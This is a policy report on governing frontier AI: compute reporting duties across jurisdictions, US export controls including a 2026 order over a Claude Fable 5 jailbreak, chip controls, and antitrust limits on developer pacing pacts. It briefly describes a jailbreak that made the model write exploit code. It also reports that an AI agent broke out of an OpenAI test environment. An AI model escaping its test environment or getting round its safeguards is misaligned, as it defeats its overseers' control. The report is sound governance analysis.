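American companies rent out most of the cloud computing that Europeans use. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European market, and European providers about 15%.

The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Cloud companies have no matching duty. If Mistral trained a model on 2,900 chips rented from Microsoft in Sweden, Microsoft would know about the run but would not have to tell the Commission. American investigators might see the records before the Commission does, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them demand data that American providers hold abroad. Mistral is also building its own data centres, so its future runs may not involve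 an outside provider.

The EU also has public computing power. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, owns the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2024 amendment that let EuroHPC set up "AI Factories", which open such machines to European users for training AI. Users apply for time and describe their projects, so EuroHPC learns more about them than a commercial cloud provider usually would. It does not have to pass this information on to the Commission's AI Office, but the Commission could probably get it anyway because it sits on EuroHPC's governing board.

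The planned gigafactories would be several times larger than JUPITER. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected seven of them, at a cost of about €30 billion. Companies would build them with some public funding. The EU could require companies that receive this money to report every run above 10^25, which would be much simpler than amending the AI Act. However, the requirement would not cover data centres that Amazon, Microsoft or Google run elsewhere in Europe.

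### Private clouds and state telecoms companies in China

Private companies run China's largest clouds. The research company Canalys put Alibaba's share of the market at 33% in early 2025, Huawei's at 18% and Tencent's at 10%. All three also develop AI models, so the cloud provider and the model developer are often the same company, as at Google. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster.

The three big state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also rent out computing power. In 2024 China Telecom announced that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, so the same state company had supplied the computing power and developed the model.

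China has not published a compute threshold, so its cloud companies have no general duty to report large training runs unless asked. But the big clouds verify their customers' real identities, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to assist state intelligence work, so an official could ask who was using 29,000 chips. For training inside the country, these arrangements are stronger than anything in SB 1047, although the public would probably never learn what officials found.

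Reporting requirements are weaker when a Chinese company trains abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data and used about 300 rented servers there. If each server had eight H100s, reaching the EU's threshold would have taken about four months. The Malaysian data centre's operator could have seen this run but had no duty to report it to Beijing or Washington. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the American rule of November 2026 is meant to stop companies avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule's 760-chip limit would cover a customer of this size.

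### India's subsidised pool

Most Indian start-ups can't afford a large cluster, so the IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of what approved users spend on computing power. The mission's pool had about 38,000 chips at the start of 2026, and in February the government announced another 20,000. More than a dozen private cloud companies supply the chips, which the government doesn't own. Officials decide which projects get the subsidy.

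No single customer could use all 38,000 chips together, because they are of several types and spread across many data centres. If one could, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 76 days. One of the largest allocations went to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, which received 4,096 H100s for six months. Those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, which is more than twice the EU's threshold and a quarter of California's.

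The government would know about such a run because it had approved the project. For customers who pay the full price, India has an unexpected substitute for SB 1047. In April 2022 CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, ordered data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's verified name, address and ownership, along with the dates and purpose of the hire. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In wrote the order to help investigate cyberattacks, and it applies to every customer, from a start-up that rents one server to a developer that rents 29,000 chips.

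Several companies that sell VPNs, which hide a user's location, removed their servers from India to avoid keeping the records the order requires. Like SB 1047, the order creates records that officials can request but doesn't require anyone to report a large training run.

American companies are building their own data centres in India. In October 2025 Google announced a \$15 billion investment in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. If Google trained a model there, there would again be no customer to identify under CERT-In's order.

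### State-linked owners in the Gulf

Khazna, the largest data centre company in the UAE, says it has about 70% of the national market. After G42 and the telecoms company e& merged their data centres, G42 owned 60% of Khazna and e& owned 40%. In 2025 e& sold its share for \$2.2 billion to MGX, an investment company that G42 set up with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both G42 and MGX. Mubadala also owns shares in G42, as do Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake.

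Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created Humain in May 2025. That October, the almost entirely state-owned oil company Aramco agreed to take a significant minority stake, with the fund remaining the majority owner.

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a law that requires data centres to report large training runs. Khazna could tell G42, its main owner, about such a run, and Humain could tell the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. In both cases the information would reach people who already direct their country's AI policy, so a formal report would add little to what they could learn by asking.

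American companies and officials can partly substitute for an outside provider. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, a large cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, so they would know about any run there. The US government attached security and reporting conditions when it approved chip sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025. It could therefore learn of a large run in Abu Dhabi through an export condition, although no general rule requires cloud companies to report one in Texas.

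### When the government owns the chips

State ownership solves the problem that know-your-customer checks were designed for. The managers of a state data centre can see how many chips a project is using and how much electricity it draws. If officials want to stop the project, they can order the managers to cut the power without first finding a company that broke a law. A state data centre also does not depend on one large customer for its survival, as a private provider might. For a government worried about a terrorist group or a reckless start-up, this direct control is better than being able to request records from a private provider such as Oracle.

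Reporting is less likely to work when the government itself wants the model. A state-owned cloud company that discovers a dangerous training run can report it only to the officials who ordered it or profit from it. Those officials could exempt the project from any reporting threshold and keep the decision secret. A private cloud company also has reasons to keep quiet, but an American prosecutor can fine it, and a rival or a journalist may expose it.

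This problem also exists in the United States. SB 1047 applied only to a "person", which it defined to include companies and other nongovernmental organisations. Under the bill, a federal laboratory could have trained a model on its own supercomputer without telling California.

A government can reduce the conflict by having one agency own the computing power and another supervise its use. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in the 1970s. The EU could do something similar by having EuroHPC report large runs to the AI Office, although the Commission would still have a role in both. India could have CERT-In check the subsidised computing pool, but the ministry responsible for the IndiaAI Mission also oversees CERT-In.

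In Abu Dhabi, separating AI policymaking from data centre ownership would require a change in leadership, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council that sets AI policy and the companies that own the data centres. American partners currently give outsiders some knowledge of what happens there. China Telecom trains its own models on Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, so it has no foreign partner that could report a training run.

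## Export controls on chips and models

Export control law limits who can send goods, software and know-how to foreign places and persons, and under what conditions. Those conditions could let Washington learn of a training run in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same law to take two American AI models offline around the world. Export controls take effect abroad without the other government's agreement, while most of the other American proposals work only within the United States unless another government copies them.

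### How American export law reaches abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which items need an export licence, and for which destinations and uses. The department's export bureau, BIS, writes the regulations and grants or refuses licences. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

An American item stays under these rules after it leaves the country, so a company in Dubai may need an American licence to resell a chip to China. The rules also cover many foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan with American software and machines. Under the foreign direct product rule, that can be enough to bring a chip under American law. In 2020 the United States applied a version of this rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei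 that September.

Under American law, an export can also take place inside the United States. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads controlled technical plans in a Californian office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export.

BIS can immediately and privately impose a licence requirement on a company by sending it an "is informed" letter. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't ask a court to cancel one merely because it is arbitrary. The company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute.

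### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both sides' accounts, which differ mainly on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

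On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals except permanent residents, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

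Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it later tested could write the same exploit code. Those models included some of its own older ones and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

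Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests for controlling a model. The first is whether the model gives an adversary something new, and the second is whether it has a dangerous ability at all. By the first test, Anthropic's results are a good argument against the order. There is also a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials who fear a leak should stop it first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. But the second test could justify withdrawing nearly any frontier model, and the department didn't tell the public which test it was using.

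The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Although no statute required it to, the company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

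### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order probably stretched the law, because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS itself explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

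The department's best reply may be that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. However, the regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer an export either.

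Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible but strained. A model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon, but that wouldn't obviously justify denying all foreigners access for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheet work. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

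The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, gave another reason to doubt that the order was lawful. One provision the department cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order applied equally to Canadians and Japanese. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on it.

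Controls based on nationality are also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a critique pointing out that the order sorted people by nationality instead of threat, so it did not address American cybercriminals. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. If developers respond by building reliable nationality checks, a similar order could leave a dangerous model available to about 340 million people.

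### Reactions abroad

The order covered allies as well as rivals, and many European politicians took it as a warning about depending on AI that others control. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan 2026), the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compares AI to electricity and warns that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

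The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making it normal for governments to cut off foreign services.

In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, companies lost access to the models overnight. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a \$5 billion fund and calls to adopt open-source models. India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, four months earlier, but membership did not protect its companies from the shutdown.

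Security professionals also objected, because they use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Staff at Luta Security, an American firm, signed an open letter against the controls. The firm compared the controls to a 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software", which was worded so broadly that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks.

### Chips, from the diffusion rule to the defence bill

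The United States has controlled advanced AI chips for longer than it has controlled models, and on firmer legal ground, because a chip is clearly a physical item that someone ships. It began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced few limits, and China, Russia and other rivals were almost completely excluded. All other countries, including India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the 27 EU members, had a national quota.

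The default quota was 790 million units of processing performance up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. At the training speed assumed for the earlier examples, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The quota would have let a country train a frontier model but not run a large industry. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole rule, giving up the clearest legal basis for controlling a model like Fable 5.

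The Trump administration replaced quotas on chip exports with negotiated deals. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025, the United States conditionally allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, or their equivalent.

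US export licences for chips partly substitute for a regulator in countries that have no AI statute. If the Emirati company G42 broke the conditions of its licences, the US Commerce Department could refuse the next shipment, and a company that plans to keep expanding would take that threat seriously. The department could also require companies to test models before release as a licence condition, but so far its stated concern has been to keep the chips from reaching China.

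Policy tightened again on November 19, 2026, when a rule took effect that restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there.

Congress wants to go further through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to consent, agreed to attach three measures, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

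| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking equipment and gives partner countries 150 days to align their own controls |

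The Chip Security Act responds to smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on the same day that he believed computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

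Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the security measures, and on-site audits would be "periodic" rather than random. A data centre that knew the audit date could borrow chips to pass, much as the French breast-implant maker PIP hid its industrial silicone from inspectors.

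### Controlling something others cannot replace

An export control works only if the country imposing it controls something others need and can't get elsewhere. This institutional assumption behind the American rules concerns markets more than courts or agencies. It holds fairly well for the best chips. It held much less well for Fable 5 if Kimi K2.7 also had the ability that alarmed officials, because anyone could download Kimi K2.7's weights and American officials couldn't withdraw them.

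Other governments have levers too, but few are as hard to replace.

| Holder | What it can withhold | Who decides | What the target could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips and closed models | Commerce Department | Accept weaker chips, or use open-weight models |
| EU | The most advanced lithography machines | Dutch government | Very little for several years |
| China | Rare earths and magnets | Ministry of Commerce | Build mines and refineries over several years |
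| India | Its market | Central government | Sell elsewhere |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Capital, energy and sites for data centres | Rulers and cabinets | Borrow and build elsewhere, at higher cost |

### Dutch machines under two governments

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC couldn't make Nvidia's best chips without them. In principle, the Netherlands therefore has at least as strong a position in the supply chain as the United States.

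The Netherlands doesn't fully control exports of ASML's machines, because they contain American parts, including a light source built in San Diego, that give Washington a claim over them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, largely because the United States asked it not to, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older types. The MATCH Act would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, where the company expects to earn about 20% of its revenue this year.

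The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common list of controlled goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. National governments grant the licences, so the European Commission can't use ASML's machines as a bargaining tool without the Dutch government's agreement. The regulation also has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. A French order could restrict the transfer of a Mistral model out of the EU, but could not easily treat sharing the model with an Indian engineer in Paris as an export.

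For now, the EU has concentrated on reducing its own dependence. Its Technological Sovereignty Package, published nine days before the Fable 5 order, is meant to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, it is also meant to ensure that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public computing. But Nolan reports that only around 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and the Commission has not confirmed who will pay for the estimated €422 billion of investment.

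### Chinese minerals, algorithms and open models

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets in cars, weapons and machine tools. Under its 2020 Export Control Law, China can require export licences and claims authority over conduct abroad. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven of the metals, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines.

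That October China copied the American method with a rule that would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign products containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value. Licences for products used to make advanced chips would have been reviewed case by case. Under a truce at the end of the month, China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. No other government has made the United States suspend an export control in this way.

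China has also restricted the export of algorithms. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. A buyer could then take over TikTok's American business but would need Beijing's permission to get the algorithm. China could restrict exports of a closed AI model in the same way, with less risk of a lawsuit than BIS faced.

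Open-weight models from Moonshot AI or DeepSeek give other countries a substitute for American ones, which weakens the American threat to cut off access. These models do not give China the power to cut anyone off. CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that the Fable 5 order had helped Chinese competitors.

China's domestic chips are less of a substitute so far, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best and Huawei's suppliers can't make enough of them. Chinese officials have still discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Washington permits. Faisal notes that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

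### Indian customers and Gulf money

India controls dual-use exports through its SCOMET list, but it makes few items on the list that frontier developers couldn't buy elsewhere. India's main leverage is access to its customers. It could block a model, as it blocked 59 Chinese apps in 2020, and the developer would lose revenue and users. But India's own software companies have built services on these models, so a ban would hurt India as soon as it hurt the developer. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, is providing Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees.

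In 1973 Arab oil producers, including Gulf states, cut off oil exports to the United States and several other countries to put pressure on them, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The importers then built emergency stocks and developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea. Today the UAE and Saudi Arabia offer AI companies cheap energy and investment. Abu Dhabi's MGX owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. But an investor with a small stake can't order a company to change a model, and developers can find other investors.

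Each side may gain leverage over the other as American companies install more chips in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi could cut off electricity to any data centre in its territory, including the one that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. The United States could respond by withholding spare parts and new chips. Either move would damage a project that both sides have paid for.

### Export controls as a safety tool

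The argument for relying on these controls is that only a few companies make the chips, and the United States can reach all of them. The government doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, wait for an accident or persuade a foreign court. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, whereas a final order under the FRONTIER Act, a damages award or a European investigation could take weeks or years. If several countries ever agreed to limit training, they could also use control over new chips against a country that refused.

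Smuggling weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. The central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled. If they all matched an H100 and worked together in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But smugglers deliver mixed batches to many buyers, who can't easily combine them.

A more serious difficulty is that the US government has rarely used chip controls to make AI safer. It has used them to stay ahead of China, and has also relaxed them in exchange for money. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, a payment that does not reduce any security risk from the sales.

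Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate at home. Past embargoes partly support their argument. After Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and cut its dependence on China from roughly 90% to 60%. But this took about a decade, and China's remaining share was still large enough to cause harm. China has worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography since losing access to ASML's best machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

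Controls can therefore delay a rival for years while giving it a reason to become independent. The delay helps safety if governments use the time to agree on rules or improve their safeguards. It is less useful if the rival ends up with its own suppliers, because the United States then loses the power to attach conditions. This risk is greater with models than with chips, since a customer can switch models in a day, while building a chip factory takes much longer.

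Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Allied governments and users also have no formal way to object. The exporter applies for the licence and negotiates its terms, so a hospital in Lyon that lost access to Fable 5 had no application to file or decision to appeal. In its account of how the June order ended, Anthropic names American agencies and companies but no foreign government, although nearly everyone the order barred was a foreign citizen.

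## Agreements among developers to slow down

Export controls can slow a foreign rival but not the American developers in the lead. In the second half of 2026, employees and executives of those companies began asking for a way to slow down together.

Their first joint appeal was the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the letter as a company and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the government (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

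Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want help. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would do better by cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a test environment, which the company says it did "at a real competitive cost".

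### The proposals of November and December

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30 he followed it with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

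The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait slows a developer most when new models take little time to build. Suppose a developer needs 100 days to build a new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 190 days, because the engineers could keep working with older models in the meantime. If AI later cut the building time to 20 days, the developer could produce 18 generations a year without a wait, about ten with a 14-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait.

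Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published a proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

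They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If the chance is one in six, the perplexity is 6, which is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

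Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A developer close to the limit could stop the first stage early and put more computing power into the second, which would make its model more capable without changing its official score.

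### Sacks's objection

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that an industry would shape rules to serve itself. There is a good case for this view, because the leading developers already have popular products and could keep earning money from them during a wait while spending less on the next model. A challenger with a better idea would lose months in which it might have overtaken them. The leaders would also supply most of the evidence on when to slow down, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a pause was necessary or just convenient for the leaders.

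*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his first appeal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

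The best reply to this objection is that Amodei's speed limit would hold back the leader most, since the leader has the strongest model to help with its research. Rivals could use the wait to catch up. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI also wants safety duties to cover only a handful of rich laboratories and to leave start-ups alone. But a pause that stops every leading developer at once would preserve their ranking, and a private agreement would let the companies decide when it ended. The objection is therefore stronger against a private agreement than against a statute that outsiders enforce.

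### Why American rivals need permission

Suppose four American developers sign a pact. For 90 days, none will train a model with more than 10^26 operations or use an unreleased model to build its successor. They will keep selling their existing products and will not discuss prices. A fifth developer refuses to join.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification, and judge most others by their effects on competition. The pact would restrict what the four companies develop, so a court might treat it harshly even though it does not set prices. Courts can fine a company \$100 million or more and imprison an executive for up to ten years, but prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only for price-fixing, bid-rigging and similar schemes.

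Private lawsuits are a more likely threat. Injured customers can claim three times their loss. Business customers that proved the delay had cost them \$200 million could collect \$600 million, and each developer could be liable for the whole sum.

The four companies could not defend the pause simply by saying that it made the public safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

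Courts are more tolerant of industry safety standards with objective criteria and fair procedures. Altman and Brockman's limits, which a developer could exceed by showing adequate safeguards, look more like such a standard than a fixed 90-day pause does.

The developers could avoid the problem in several ways, and the safest is a statute. Congress could exempt the pact, or it could impose the wait itself, as Amodei proposes, and then the companies would not need an agreement.

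Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote for emergencies, also lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and gives those that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The Justice Department and the FTC help approve and monitor the agreement. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for a pause in AI training, the government would have to show that the pause served national defence, which the Act defines broadly.

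Informal government encouragement would not shield developers from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their price scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September therefore offers little protection. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

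The developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. In either, the agency states whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan. Neither binds private plaintiffs or the states, and the 26 attorneys general have already taken a position.

Each developer can still pause on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a pact. But if executives privately assured each other that they would all stop, a court could infer an agreement from those assurances and the matching pauses.

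The pact assumes that the frontier developers are a few private rivals under one competition law, and that one government can bind them all. The last condition matters because the fifth developer could train throughout the 90 days unless the government stopped it, and the other four would then have reason to leave the pact.

### EU competition law

The EU has no frontier developer, but its competition law would apply to the American pact because the four companies sell their models in Europe. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and expressly mentions limits on technical development. The European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

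An American antitrust exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters relied on a US statute that exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this defense because the statute permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both laws. A pause that Congress had ordered would therefore be easier to defend under EU law than one it had only allowed.

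Article 101 exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and risk a fine if they are wrong.

The closest precedents are agreements to protect the environment. In 1999 the European Commission exempted washing-machine makers who had agreed to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. But in 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to power companies' joint plan to close five old coal plants, because it expected higher electricity prices to outweigh the environmental gain. A training pause is more like the coal plan, since both withhold something that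 customers want.

Suppose the 90-day delay cost European users €1 billion, and a catastrophe would cost them €10 trillion. The pause would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 10,000. The developers would have to persuade the Commission that it would reduce the risk by that much, and they have no accident statistics like those of the car or airline industries. They would also have to explain why separate pauses, or their existing duties under the AI Act, would not achieve the same result. The last condition is easier to meet, because they would still compete on price and existing products, and the fifth developer would remain in the market.

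The Commission can issue informal guidance on new questions like these, but it has reason to be suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The pact among AI developers is meant to improve safety, but the developers would first have to convince an official that this was the real reason for it.

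### Chinese exemptions, state orders and open weights

The American developers don't generally sell their frontier models in mainland China, so the comparable case there would be a similar pact among four Chinese developers. China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology. Article 20 exempts agreements for certain purposes, including serving public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief, and lets the State Council add others. For most of these purposes, the companies must show that the agreement won't severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces the law.

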